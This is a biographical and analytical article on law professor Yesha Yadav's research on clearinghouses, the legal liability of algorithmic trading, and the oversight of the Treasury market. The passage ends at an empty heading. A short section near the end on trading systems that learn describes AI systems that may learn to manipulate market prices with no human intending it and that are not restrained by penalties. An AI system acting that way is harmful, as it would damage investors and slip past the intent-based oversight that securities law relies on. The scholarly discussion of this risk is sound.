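# Yesha Yadav: Career and Research on Financial Market Structure

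## Education, legal practice, posts at Vanderbilt and first research on clearinghouses

Yesha Yadav is a professor at Vanderbilt Law School in Nashville, Tennessee. She writes about market structure, meaning the venues, firms, technology and rules through which people trade an asset. Her first major article was about derivatives and clearinghouses. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on another asset, such as a loan, a share or a bond. A clearinghouse, also known as a central counterparty, is a firm that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, so it bears the loss if one side defaults. It protects itself mainly with margin, the cash or securities a trader posts to cover possible losses on a position. Her later research covers trading algorithms, the market for US government debt, and digital assets.

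### Education and legal practice

Yadav studied law and modern languages (French and German) at the University of Cambridge, where she took first-class honours. She then earned a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Harvard. She focused at Harvard on financial regulation, payment systems and terrorist financing, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Curriculum Vitae of Yesha Yadav* (March 2025).

From August 2004 to July 2008 she practised in the London and Paris offices of Clifford Chance, an international law firm. Her group handled financial regulation and derivatives, and her own work ranged from bank capital rules to exchanges and clearing systems. The firm also lent her to the European Payments Council, which represents banks and payment companies, as a legal adviser on the Single Euro Payments Area. Vanderbilt Law School's *Yesha Yadav joins Vanderbilt’s law faculty as assistant professor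 of law* describes that project as an effort to join up national payment markets across the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

In August 2008, a few weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Yadav left practice and joined the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research body in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a senior research associate. In 2009 she served as its interim research director. She worked on its May 2009 plan for regulatory reform, which warned that clearinghouses would create "mega-concentrations of counterparty risk". She later cited that passage in her own article.

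From 2009 to 2011 she was legal counsel at the World Bank, where she worked on insolvency and creditor rights, including assessing how well countries' laws protected lenders when a borrower failed. In the 2010–11 academic year she also co-taught international finance at Georgetown University with Chris Brummer, later a frequent co-author. Her 2013 article on clearinghouses combines her earlier work on derivatives in London and Paris with her work on creditor rights at the Bank.

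### Posts at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt hired Yadav as an assistant professor in 2011 and promoted her to associate professor in 2014 and full professor in July 2016. She has co-directed the LL.M. program since then, and she took the Milton R. Underwood Chair in July 2022. Her courses have covered securities regulation, corporate bankruptcy, financial regulation, cryptocurrencies, and market microstructure, the study of how trading on a market works.

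According to the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Yadav won the Hall-Hartman teaching award, which students decide, in 2015 and 2020. She held a school fellowship from 2017 to 2019. The university then chose her as one of eleven Chancellor Faculty Fellows, a two-year position with $40,000 a year for research, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Yesha Yadav named to 2019 cohort of Chancellor Faculty Fellows*. In 2022, she won a Chancellor's Award for Research for an article on the regulation of the US Treasury market.

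In August 2020, Yadav became Vanderbilt Law School's first associate dean for diversity, equity and community. The school's *Yesha Yadav named associate dean for diversity, equity and community* lists her duties as liaising with the university's diversity offices, working on recruitment, retention and the curriculum, and supporting student groups. She was also to act on a report on racial injustice, which a steering committee that included her had drawn up after the killing of George Floyd. The report's proposals for the school included a new office for diversity and inclusion.

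Her title has since changed to associate dean and director of "Culture and Community". The change probably dates from the spring or early summer of 2025. Her CV from March of that year has the old title, and by July a search engine had indexed the new one in *Yesha Yadav*, a profile on the website of the economic consultancy Analysis Group.

On October 5, 2026, Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Law News* announced that Yadav would discuss prediction markets at DC FinTech Week. The school's site then had an Office of Culture & Community. *Featured speakers*, a list from the Point Zero Forum policy conference, describes her as a professor, an associate dean and a board member of the Fintech Foundation. She very likely still holds the professorship, but the deanship is a little less certain because the speaker list is undated.

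Outside the university, much of her advisory work has been for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets. She sat on its Technology Advisory Committee from January 2018 to February 2022. There she co-chaired the subcommittee on distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains) and belonged to another on algorithmic trading, in which a computer program decides on and sends the orders. In April 2024 she joined a subcommittee on the future of finance, whose subjects include generative AI in derivatives markets. The CV also lists:

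- honorary advisor to India's commission on financial services law reform, 2012–2013
- two task forces of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in 2013 and 2014
- the Tennessee advisory committee to the US Commission on Civil Rights, 2016–2024, where she led a report on court fines and fees
- the Nasdaq Hearings Panel, which decides regulatory cases arising on that exchange, from November 2018
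- the advisory board of the Digital Dollar Project, a non-profit group that studies new forms of money, from January 2024

Analysis Group presents her to clients as an expert on financial regulation and bankruptcy. According to its profile of her, she has testified at deposition. She also gave evidence to a Senate committee in 2023.

### Why regulators turned to clearinghouses

Before 2008, banks and other large firms mostly traded credit derivatives "over the counter", or directly with one another. The insurer AIG sold enormous amounts of protection this way, and when it could not meet its obligations, the US government rescued it at a cost of about $180 billion. As a remedy, G-20 leaders agreed in September 2009 that all standardized derivatives should go through central counterparties by the end of 2012. Griffith (2013) quotes the agreement at length in *Clearinghouse Hope or Hype?*. The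 Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the idea part of US law.

When two members of a clearinghouse agree on a trade, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones, one with each member. This step, called novation, means that neither member depends on the other's ability to pay. The clearinghouse revalues every position at least daily and calls for more margin when a position loses value. Each member also pays into a shared default fund. If a member fails, its own money covers the losses first, and the surviving members bear the rest.

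Supporters of the reform could point to the clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet, which wound down or transferred Lehman's portfolio of interest-rate swaps, with a face value of $9 trillion, by early October 2008 without using its default fund. In *The Problematic Case of Clearinghouses in Complex Markets*, Yadav (2013) countered with the stock market crash of October 1987, when the clearing operations of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Options Clearing Corporation nearly shut down for lack of funds. Her main objection, though, concerned the particular contracts that regulators were now sending to be cleared.

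### The risk of a loan without the rights

A bank that makes a loan ordinarily bears the risk that the borrower will not repay, and it has legal rights that help it reduce that risk. It can demand information, forbid further borrowing, take security over the borrower's assets, reschedule the debt, and press its claim in bankruptcy. In a securitization, the bank sells loans to a separate company that issues bonds backed by them. Investors in the bonds take the risk, but the rights are divided among the original lender, the firm that collects the payments, the issuer and the investors.

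A credit derivative further separates a lender's rights from its risk. The most common kind is the credit default swap, in which the protection seller receives a regular premium and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a named borrower or bond defaults. A lender that buys this protection passes the risk to the seller and keeps its rights, but has little reason to use them. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called such a lender an "empty creditor".

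Yadav examined what happens when a clearinghouse stands between the two parties to the swap. The clearinghouse may have to cover losses on a loan to a company with which it has no contract. She called this gap the "derivatives deficit".

Her own illustration has a lender, a protection seller and a borrower, and some invented figures show how it works. Bank A has lent $100 million to Company C and has bought protection on the whole loan from Bank B, through a clearinghouse. In normal times the clearinghouse does little more than pass A's premiums on to B. Then a crisis comes. C defaults, its lenders can expect to recover only 40 cents on the dollar, and B collapses as well. The clearinghouse owes A $60 million. It holds $25 million of B's margin and $5 million that B had paid into the default fund, which leaves $30 million for the surviving members to find. If there are ten of them, of equal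 size, each loses $3 million on a loan it never made. (Many clearinghouses put in some of their own capital before drawing on the survivors. The example leaves that out.)

If rescheduling the loan had kept C in business and brought in $70 million, the loss would have been $30 million. B's own money would have covered it, and the other members would have paid nothing. But only A had the right to reschedule, and A was fully protected. A might even prefer C to go bankrupt if its swap pays out on a bankruptcy but not on a restructuring. The clearinghouse had no standing to negotiate with C, even though it had good reason to.

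In a second version, A and B run into financial trouble while C stays healthy. A has sold the risk and B is too close to failure to care, so nobody monitors C, and it can grow riskier at the clearinghouse's expense.

All this depends on the clearinghouse being stuck with B's side of the swap. If it can sell the position quickly, as LCH.Clearnet did with Lehman's, it doesn't need a seat among C's creditors. Yadav replies that Lehman was a single failed member, that credit derivatives are notoriously hard to value, and that they are expensive to sell in a distressed market. That is plausible, but the article argues only that a clearinghouse could lose money through the derivatives deficit, and cites no case in which one did.

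### What members do with shared losses

Sharing losses also changes how members behave. Yadav compares a clearinghouse to the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the others go hungry. Clearinghouse members do best as a group if everyone trades prudently, but each can earn more by taking a large risk, because the group will bear part of the loss. They also have less reason to check on one another, since they expect the clearinghouse to do it.

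The clearinghouse will not always have the facts either. A bank might hold a mix of good and bad mortgage securities, clear a swap on the good ones, and leave the bad ones in private contracts. The cleared trade looks safe to the other members. But heavy losses on the private contracts could bring down the bank, and a collapse in the housing market would hurt both sets of securities.

Yadav doubts that the clearinghouse would know how much more margin to ask for. Even JPMorgan Chase, a bank with a strong reputation for managing risk, badly misjudged its own credit derivatives in 2012. Margin high enough to cover every disaster would also drive traders back to the private market, which the reform was meant to shrink.

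### The powers Yadav proposed

Yadav expected clearinghouses to remain central to derivatives markets, so she looked for ways to strengthen them. She proposed giving them some of the tools that lenders and insurers use.

They could collect information from firms that are not members, including banks, mortgage companies and large listed companies, but not from households or small businesses. They might also use the records of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, and perhaps regulators' databases. Outside experts and regulators would audit how they used this information.

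A clearinghouse that had paid out on a swap would also take over the lender's claim against the borrower. Insurers routinely do this, and call it subrogation. After an insurer pays for a policyholder's damaged car, for example, it can pursue the driver who caused the crash. In the example above, the clearinghouse would take A's place among C's creditors. Yadav would also let the clearinghouse act before a default, for instance by pressing a failing company to restructure.

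Finally, the clearinghouse could discipline careless lending by setting underwriting standards, fining members who bring it reckless firms, or refusing to clear for those firms. Lenders who wanted to sell their loans would then have a reason to make better ones.

The article does not really solve one problem with subrogation. A trader can buy protection on a loan it does not own, known as a naked swap, and so have no lender's rights to hand over. Yadav recognizes this but argues that naked swaps make the powers more necessary, because they can push the clearinghouse's exposure far above the value of the debt. Her example is the car-parts maker Delphi, which entered bankruptcy in 2005 with about $5.2 billion of bonds and loans and about $28 billion of swaps written on them. The example does show the danger, but a clearinghouse standing behind all those swaps could have inherited at most $5.2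 billion of claims. It would need some new right to cover the rest, and the article does not define one.

Yadav herself raises two further doubts, that members might use the new powers to spy on or pressure their rivals, and that the clearinghouse would begin to look like a regulator. She answers that more power would bring more scrutiny and that dissatisfied firms could take their business elsewhere. The second answer is weak where the law requires clearing and few clearinghouses handle a given product.

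### Roe, Griffith and Squire

Other legal scholars doubted the reform at the time, mostly for different reasons. Roe (2013), in *Clearinghouse Overconfidence*, which thanks Yadav for comments, argued that a clearinghouse mostly shifts losses from its members to outsiders, who may be just as important to the financial system. Roe also thought the reform was designed for the wrong kind of crisis. A clearinghouse is built to contain the failure of one firm, but in 2008 mortgage securities lost value across the whole system and many firms weakened together.

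Yadav's proposed seat among the creditors would do little about a collapse on that scale. Her plan to discipline lenders might help if it prevented enough bad loans, but that is a lot to expect of an institution whose members profit from trading volume.

Griffith agreed that clearing shifts risk to outsiders and added two structural objections. There are many clearinghouses, each handling only some products, so a failed bank's gains in one cannot offset its losses in another. Because each clearinghouse specializes, a fall in one kind of asset hits all its members at once. Margin calls force them to sell, the sales push prices lower, and lower prices bring more margin calls. Griffith shared Yadav's worry about members' incentives but drew a different lesson, urging regulators to keep experimenting with alternatives.

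Squire's *Clearinghouses and the Rapid Resolution of Bankrupt Financial Firms* (2013) accepted much of this but still found a benefit. In Squire's example, Firm A owes Firm B $100, and B owes Firm C $100. B goes bankrupt with $200 of other assets and $300 of other debts. Without a clearinghouse, A pays its $100 into B's estate, which then has $300 to meet $400 of claims. Every creditor gets 75 cents on the dollar, so C receives $75 and the others share $225. With a clearinghouse, B's two $100 contracts cancel out, A's payment goes to C in full, and the other creditors share $200.

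So $25 has moved from outsiders to C, as Roe would predict. But C also gets its money at once, whereas in an ordinary bankruptcy nobody is paid until the trustee has established all the claims. The outsiders are paid sooner too, because the trustee has fewer claims to sort out. Squire argued that this keeps cash moving in a crisis and reduces doubt about which firms are solvent.

Roe granted that clearing can speed up settlement, but he and Squire disagree about how much speed matters when the underlying assets have lost their value. Faster payment does not restore the value of a bad mortgage, but it can help with the other problem Roe described in 2008, when firms stopped dealing with each other because they could not tell who was sound. Squire and Griffith disagree less about margin calls than they appear to. Squire argued that clearinghouses follow mechanical rules and do not demand more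 collateral because of a rumour, as frightened creditors do. Those rules do not prevent margin calls when prices are actually falling.

None of the three made Yadav's point about the missing rights over the loan, which remains the distinctive part of her article. She returned to clearing years later in work on the Treasury market.

### The Supreme Court citation

The US Supreme Court cited the article in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), a patent case. Alice held patents on a computerized method for settling trades through a third party, so that neither side could pay without receiving anything in return. The Court unanimously held the claims invalid because they covered an abstract idea carried out on an ordinary computer. To show how common the idea was, Justice Clarence Thomas described the use of a clearing house in his opinion as "a building block of the modern economy"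 and cited Yadav and a textbook on risk management. The cited pages explain what clearinghouses do, and the Court did not need to consider her argument that they were unsafe.

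## Algorithmic trading and the limits of legal liability, 2014 to 2019

In her clearinghouse article, Yadav described an institution that might have to cover losses it could not control. She then turned to a related problem, in which a trading firm's faulty program does more damage than the firm could pay for. Between 2015 and 2019 she published several articles on algorithmic trading in the stock market and on the exchanges that host it. They mostly concern high-frequency trading, in which algorithms place very large numbers of orders at speeds measured in thousandths or millionths of a second. By the estimates she used, which date from 2009 to the mid-2010s, high-frequency trading made up 50 to 70% of US share trading.

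### Preset algorithms and prices

The simplest trading algorithm is a single instruction, such as to buy 1,000 shares of a company when the price reaches $50. For a working strategy, the programmer also has to specify which data to collect, when to send and cancel orders, how much to buy and at what price, how the firm's own orders will move the market, what to do if something unexpected happens, and when to stop. Nobody can approve trades one by one at high speed, so the firm has to settle all this before the trading day begins. It has to guess what the market will be like and how other firms' programs will behave, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

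In *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015), Yadav accepted that algorithms make prices reflect news faster. But she argued that they also make prices a poorer guide to which companies will use investors' money well. Short periods are easier to model than long ones, so firms write programs that trade on very short-term price movements. According to research she cites, aggressive high-frequency traders are best at predicting prices about three to four seconds ahead. Investors who study a company's prospects earn less from their research because they compete with much faster traders who can anticipate their orders. As a result, they do less research, and prices reflect less information about those prospects.

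The damage to investment in the wider economy is an inference, and the opposite is arguable. If algorithms ignore a company's long-term prospects, careful research should become more profitable because fewer people are acting on it. The effect depends largely on how much of that profit the fast traders capture.

In *Insider Trading and Market Structure* (2016), Yadav called high-frequency traders "structural insiders". Their speed and closeness to the exchanges let them receive new information, trade on it and move the price before the rest of the market sees it. She returned to the comparison in *Insider Information and the Limits of Insider Trading*, asking why the law treats these traders differently from corporate insiders.

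### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Her fullest account of the legal problem is *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016). Its argument is based on the claims that errors are unavoidable in preset trading and that they spread quickly because programs on many exchanges react to one another. The paper relies on two events for much of this argument.

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and then rebounded. That September, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the crash to a mutual fund in Kansas. The fund had programmed an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. Many high-speed traders then withdrew, and prices fell further.

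In April 2015 the Justice Department and the CFTC offered a different explanation for the crash. They accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house, of spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the complaint, his fake orders made up about 29% of all sell orders for E-minis on the day of the crash. Other scholars were sceptical, including Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who disputed that Sarao could have been a proximate cause.

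Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020 a federal judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Neither offence requires proof that he caused the crash, so the plea did not settle the dispute over his role in it.

Yadav thought the crash supported her argument whether Sarao or the mutual fund set it off. Sarao was a small trader who could never have paid for the damage. If the fund set it off, the cause was an ordinary sale, and there may have been nobody to punish.

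Knight Capital, a well-established trading firm, is a simpler case. On August 1, 2012, it tried to send 212 customer orders to the New York Stock Exchange, but its faulty software sent more than four million orders to trade over 397 million shares. Knight lost about $460 million in about 45 minutes. The exchange treated the trades as final, and a rival, Getco, later bought the nearly bankrupt firm.

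The Knight case shows how fast a mistake can grow, but it is weaker evidence of harm to others. The $460 million was Knight's own loss, which the firm already had a strong incentive to avoid. Other traders suffered some disruption, though. In the first half hour, the exchanges where Knight was active handled 4.4 million more trades than on the previous day, while activity on Nasdaq fell. Yadav does not estimate the cost of this disruption.

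### Intent, negligence and strict liability

To prove fraud or manipulation under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, the authorities must show that a trader meant to deceive. Automation makes this easier when the scheme is familiar, because the program and the record of its orders are evidence. The brokerage Trillium, for instance, spoofed the market 46,000 times over several weeks and left a clear record.

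Yadav was more worried about tactics that disrupt the market in the course of a lawful strategy. A trader who wants the best place in the queue may send thousands of orders and cancel nearly all of them. This gets in competitors' way, but the trader is only trying to get a good price. According to the research firm Nanex, Citadel Securities once sent 65,000 orders in under a minute to buy 100 shares of Penn National Gaming, and cancelled every one. Citadel said it had sent its bursts of orders by mistake, and regulators accepted this. If many firms trade this way on purpose, it is hard to call any one of them a fraud. Dishonest traders then have a reason to switch from older forms of manipulation, which Rule 10b-5 covers, to newer ones that it misses.

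Under a negligence rule, liability depends instead on whether the firm took reasonable care. The SEC used such a rule against Knight: the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to keep reasonable controls on the orders they send to exchanges. Knight's staff had not acted on emails warning of the fault. Even so, the SEC needed more than 14 months to make its case, reportedly with help from a whistleblower, and the fine was $12 million.

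Yadav draws on an economic theory in which reasonable care requires only those precautions that cost no more than the harm they prevent. A firm that meets this standard may still cause losses, and it does not have to compensate the victims. Yadav argued that in automated markets these remaining losses can be enormous. Many firms program their algorithms in similar ways, so the algorithms react to an error together. High-speed traders also hold shares only briefly and can leave the market at almost no cost, so buyers may disappear just when sellers need them. She cites a study that counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, each over in about a second and a half.

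If errors can spread this far, the expected harm is larger, which is a reason for regulators to raise the standard of reasonable care. Yadav answered that a stricter standard would produce more offenders than regulators could pursue, and that firms might take bigger risks to recover the cost of compliance. The point about enforcement is persuasive, but the one about bigger risks is less so, because a profitable risk would tempt a firm whatever it had already spent on controls.

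Strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm regardless of carelessness or intent, would remove the need to argue about whether a firm took enough care. Yadav contrasted a trading firm with a toy manufacturer. If the manufacturer expects 5% of its toys to be defective, it can track them and set money aside for claims. A trading firm cannot estimate its errors in this way, and no amount of care will prevent all of them.

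On its own, this is not a strong objection. Tort law often applies strict liability to dangerous activities because care cannot make them safe, and the liability gives people a reason to do less of them. The bigger problem is that the firm may be unable to pay damages.

A hypothetical firm with $10 million in capital has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm in a given year. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm cannot lose more than its capital, so it expects to pay only 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. A $1 million safeguard that removed the risk entirely would save the market as a whole ten times its cost, but it would save the firm only $100,000. Raising the damages would not change the firm's incentive, since it has nothing more to pay. Yadav asked why traders would not "go for broke" if even a minor mistake could wipe them out.

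The same limit weakens negligence and fraud claims too, except where a trader risks prison.

### Shared blame and trading data

Courts often divide damages among everyone who contributed to a harm. Yadav doubted that this could work when the contributors are programs reacting to one another. In a 2013 incident, a faulty Goldman Sachs algorithm bought around 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes. By some estimates, volume was hundreds of times its normal level, but other traders went on dealing with Goldman at a profit. (The exchanges later agreed to unwind these trades, so Goldman escaped Knight's fate.)

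It is not clear what the other firms should have done. If their programs keep trading on bad information, the error spreads, but if they all stop, nobody is left to trade with and prices may collapse. A regulator who can't say which response was right will struggle to show that either was negligent.

Automated markets record everything, and an SEC rule requires exchanges to report every quote and order to a central database, but Yadav thought these records helped less than one might expect. Nanex processed over a trillion bytes of US market data for one day in August 2011, up from 250 billion the year before. Much of this data consists of cancelled orders, errors and quirks of the exchange that collected it. The same records can also support different explanations, as the two official accounts of the Flash Crash show.

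Traders understand their own algorithms far better than regulators do, and they can use this to bargain for a lesser charge. The SEC settled its first Rule 10b-5 case against an algorithmic trading firm, Athena Capital Research, in October 2014, five years after the trades. Yadav acknowledged that the delay might only reflect the agency's other priorities after the financial crisis.

### Making exchanges pay

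Since the law could not reliably restrain traders, Yadav turned to the exchanges to prevent the harm. An exchange sees suspicious orders before any regulator does, knows its traders' histories and can halt trading. But it earns fees from those traders, so it may hesitate to discipline the busiest ones. Commentators criticized the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, for example, for failing to discipline Sarao even though it had noticed his problematic trades well before the Flash Crash.

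Yadav proposed that when a trader could not pay for all the losses from a disruption, the exchange should be strictly liable for the rest. In the invented example, the firm would pay its $10 million and the exchange would owe $990 million. The exchange's expected cost would be $9.9 million, so it would have good reason to insist on the $1 million safeguard.

Exchanges would also contribute to a Market Disruption Fund to cover claims too large for one exchange to pay. Investors could claim from the fund, which would then pursue the trader. Yadav also suggested slowing trading at dangerous moments, such as the release of important economic news, to give exchanges more time to react.

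The proposal looks inconsistent with Yadav's rejection of strict liability for traders. She had rejected it because traders can't foresee their errors, and an exchange is no better at foreseeing a bug in somebody else's program. She answered that an exchange can do more about such errors. It can gather information on many traders, warn them, and trigger a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too sharply. The distinction is reasonable, and the toy manufacturer comparison helps to support it, although Yadav did not use the comparison this way. An exchange with hundreds of traders has a better chance of estimating how many will go wrong in a year than one firm has of foreseeing its own failure. The estimate would still be rough, because very large failures are rare.

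In her summary of *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav conceded that exchange liability and the fund could lead traders to take more risks. An exchange could respond by demanding more capital from risky firms or charging them more. She expected exchanges to raise their fees and traders to pass the cost on to investors.

Defenders of high-speed trading point out that it saves investors money, and Yadav cites some of their evidence. Albert Menkveld found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank by almost half after a major high-frequency firm began trading on the exchange he studied. Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors found that high-frequency firms make prices more efficient, at least over a few seconds, and in separate work that they can calm sudden price swings.

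These findings are a good argument against driving high-speed traders out of the market. They are less relevant to Yadav's main concern, because a market where trading is cheap almost every day can still break down occasionally. Many high-speed traders cut back just as conditions worsened in the Flash Crash, and again when Treasury prices spiked in October 2014.

### Policing a divided market

The 2016 proposal depended on exchanges being able to monitor trading. In *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*, Yadav (2019) argued that they no longer could. The New York Stock Exchange had once handled about 80% of the trading in the shares it listed. By 2019, its group of exchanges handled around 24% of all US share trading and Nasdaq about 20%. Roughly 35% took place in "dark pools", lightly regulated venues that generally do not publish the prices on offer.

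A manipulator can spread orders over several venues so that none of them sees the whole scheme. Expulsion from one venue is a weak threat when a trader can use another. A strict exchange also loses business to a lax one, which keeps its fees but bears only part of the damage.

This weakens the case for strict liability that Yadav had made three years earlier, because an exchange that can't see most of the trading is in much the same position as a trader who can't prevent every error. She nevertheless kept the proposal and extended it. Dark pools would have a similar duty to police trading and would be liable if they failed, and exchanges would lose their immunity from lawsuits over their work as regulators. She hoped that venues with their own money at stake would start sharing information. She also considered forcing trading back onto a few large exchanges, but doubted that investors would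 give up the choice and lower fees they were used to.

In the 2019 article, the fund would draw first on the trader's money, then on the money of the venue where the trader was most active, and then on the other venues' contributions. A venue at fault might have to pay in more afterwards.

A clearinghouse handles a member's default in much the same way. In 2013, Yadav had argued that sharing losses gives clearinghouse members less reason to monitor one another, but she now argued that a shared fund would make trading venues monitor one another more. Charging the venue at fault first partly reconciles the two positions. But the other venues could hardly monitor a competitor without access to its records, and Yadav relied mostly on the fund itself to get venues to share them.

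A lawsuit had meanwhile tested part of the exchanges' immunity. The city of Providence and several pension funds sued seven exchanges for selling high-speed firms faster data feeds, space for their computers next to the exchange's own, and special order types. In *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets* (2017), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the exchanges were not absolutely immune and let the case go ahead. As Yadav explained, the court reasoned that an exchange acts as a business, not a regulator, when it sells such products. Her own proposal goes further and would also expose exchanges to claims over their policing of the market.

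In 2022 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, dismissed the investors' remaining claims in *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets* without prejudice, because they could not show that the exchanges' products had harmed them. Their expert had compared trades in which a high-speed firm took up a slower firm's order with trades between two slower firms, and estimated losses of nearly $480,000 a day from the difference in a sample of 100 stocks. But he had not tracked which firms used the products, so his analysis could not connect the losses to the products.

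Claims on Yadav's fund could fail for the same reason, unless the fund paid them without tracing each loss to a cause. The 2016 article does not specify the details of compensation.

### Trading systems that learn

Yadav wrote mainly about programs that follow rules fixed in advance, though two footnotes in the 2016 article mention AI. One lists early research on predicting share prices with neural networks. The other discusses a 2015 article by the law professor Gregory Scopino, *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* Scopino observed that a trading system with advanced AI may do things its owner never intended, which makes it hard to know whom to blame.

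A March 2025 study by the International Organization of Securities Commissions found algorithmic trading among the main uses of AI at regulated financial firms, according to ICSI, India's professional body for company secretaries. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems can appear to manipulate markets without any human intending it, and that laws that depend on tracing intent to a person are poorly equipped to handle this. *Artificial Insider* (2026) makes a similar point about insider trading, arguing that firms need AI-specific policies because penalties and moral pressure don't restrain AI systems as they do people.

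Learning systems make the problem of intent worse than in Yadav's account. She noted that investigators can look for a trader's purpose in the program of a preset algorithm. A learning system that floods the market with orders because this made money in training may contain no instruction to do so. Her point about unavoidable error probably still holds, with some adjustment. A learning system can adapt during the day, so it depends less on guesses made beforehand, but it has still learned from past markets and may do badly in a crisis that doesn't resemble them.

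A law can avoid the problem of proving intent by prohibiting the effect of the conduct. Yadav gives the example of the Commodity Exchange Act, which prohibits orders that cause untrue prices in derivatives markets, without requiring proof of a plan to deceive. Such a rule could apply to a firm whose system had learned by itself to manipulate prices. But if the firm had $10 million in capital and had caused $1 billion in harm, it still could not pay for most of the loss.

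## The structure and oversight of the Treasury market, 2019 to 2026

The high-speed firms that Yadav had studied in the stock market were also trading Treasuries, which are US government debt securities. By June 2019 she had written a paper on that market, *The Myth of Risk-Free Markets*. Vanderbilt University's *Think Treasuries are risk-free?* (2019) called it the first legal analysis of how patchy rules and new trading technology had left the market exposed to shocks. She published further articles in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and testified to a House task force in April 2026. Throughout, she has argued that the government will almost certainly repay its debt but that investors can't always count on finding a buyer for their Treasuries.

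### Uses of Treasuries and who trades them

Investors held about $30.8 trillion of tradable Treasuries in March 2026. Traders use Treasury prices as a benchmark for shares, corporate bonds, loans and derivatives. Banks hold Treasuries because regulators want them to have assets they can sell quickly. Foreign central banks hold reserves in them, and clearinghouses accept them as margin. Issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, have more recently started buying them too.

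Treasuries are also the most common collateral for repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. A fund might sell $10 million of Treasuries to a dealer for $9.9 million and buy them back the next day for slightly more, with the difference serving as interest. If the fund fails overnight, the dealer can sell the Treasuries to recover its money.

The market centres on the primary dealers, a group of 24 large banks and investment firms. They bid at the government's auctions, trade with investors, and lend and borrow in the repo market. They also trade on separate interdealer platforms, mostly in the newest bonds. Yadav and Younger (2025), in *Central Clearing the U.S. Treasury Market*, put average trading in one week of October 2024 at $821 billion a day, including $443 billion in the interdealer market.

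The government promises to pay interest on each Treasury bond and to repay it on a fixed date, but it doesn't promise to buy the bond back earlier. An owner who needs cash before then has to find a buyer, usually a dealer. Dealers have limited money, and capital rules limit how much they can hold. When too many owners sell at once, dealers offer lower prices or stop buying, so owners may be unable to get a fair price even though they can be sure of repayment at maturity.

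### The price spike of October 2014

On October 15, 2014, shortly after 9:30 a.m., Treasury prices shot up and fell back within about 15 minutes. Yields, which move in the opposite direction to prices, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and recovered. Only three daily swings since 1998 had been larger, and each had followed important policy news, while no such news preceded this one. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that statistically such a move should happen once in three billion years. A similar move followed in June 2018.

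Five federal agencies investigated the 2014 spike, known as the Flash Rally, for a year and found no single cause. The CFTC had to negotiate an information-sharing agreement before it could send its data to the other agencies. The agencies discovered that high-speed firms had come to dominate the interdealer market, accounting for more than half of the trading that day. Reporters later found that eight of the ten biggest traders on the largest interdealer platform were high-speed firms.

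### Divided oversight

These discoveries are central to Yadav's 2021 *Columbia Law Review* article, *The Failed Regulation of U.S. Treasury Markets*. The SEC is the main regulator of the markets for shares and corporate bonds, but at least five regulators share oversight of Treasuries, and none of them leads. The Treasury Department writes the rules, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helps run the auctions. The SEC and FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, supervise securities firms, the Federal Reserve supervises banks, and the CFTC supervises derivatives. Yadav granted that this arrangement pools expertise, but no agency has a full view of the market, and even simple changes require long negotiations.

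Treasury trading is also lightly regulated. Yadav cites an industry expert's estimate that about 46 of the thousands of rules for stockbrokers apply to brokers in Treasuries. That count is crude, but she also gives examples of gaps in the rules. Regulators were unsure whether the ban on trading ahead of a client's order covered Treasuries, and platforms that traded only Treasuries were exempt from the usual rules on disclosure and fair access.

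Yadav also did not expect traders to police one another. Primary dealers once had a reason to look after the market because it gave them a profitable business. High-speed firms have taken much of that business under lighter rules, and they can leave with little loss if something goes wrong. The dealers now have less to lose and more reason to take risks themselves.

By the time the article appeared, Yadav could cite a much bigger failure. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors tried to sell Treasuries for cash and many could not find buyers. The Federal Reserve provided more than $1 trillion of support. The episode is strong evidence that the market is fragile, but weaker evidence that divided oversight is the cause, because mutual funds, hedge funds and foreign governments all sold at once and dealers could not absorb the bonds. A lead regulator might have noticed how much hedge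 funds had borrowed, but it could not have stopped the rush for cash.

Yadav proposed a formal agreement among the agencies on sharing information and enforcing rules. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis, would lead the coordination. She also proposed mandatory clearing, so that traders would share the losses if one of them failed and have a reason to monitor each other. Both this proposal and her 2019 plan for trading venues are hard to reconcile with her 2013 doubts about shared losses.

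The law professor Anna Gelpern reviewed the article and an early draft of its successor in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship. She thought the two papers were most valuable for separating the safety of the government's promise to pay from the safety of the market where investors trade it. She agreed with Yadav about the problems of information and coordination, but was "sour on FSOC" and unsure about having the debtor regulate the market for its own debt.

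### Why the same dealers can fail everyone at once

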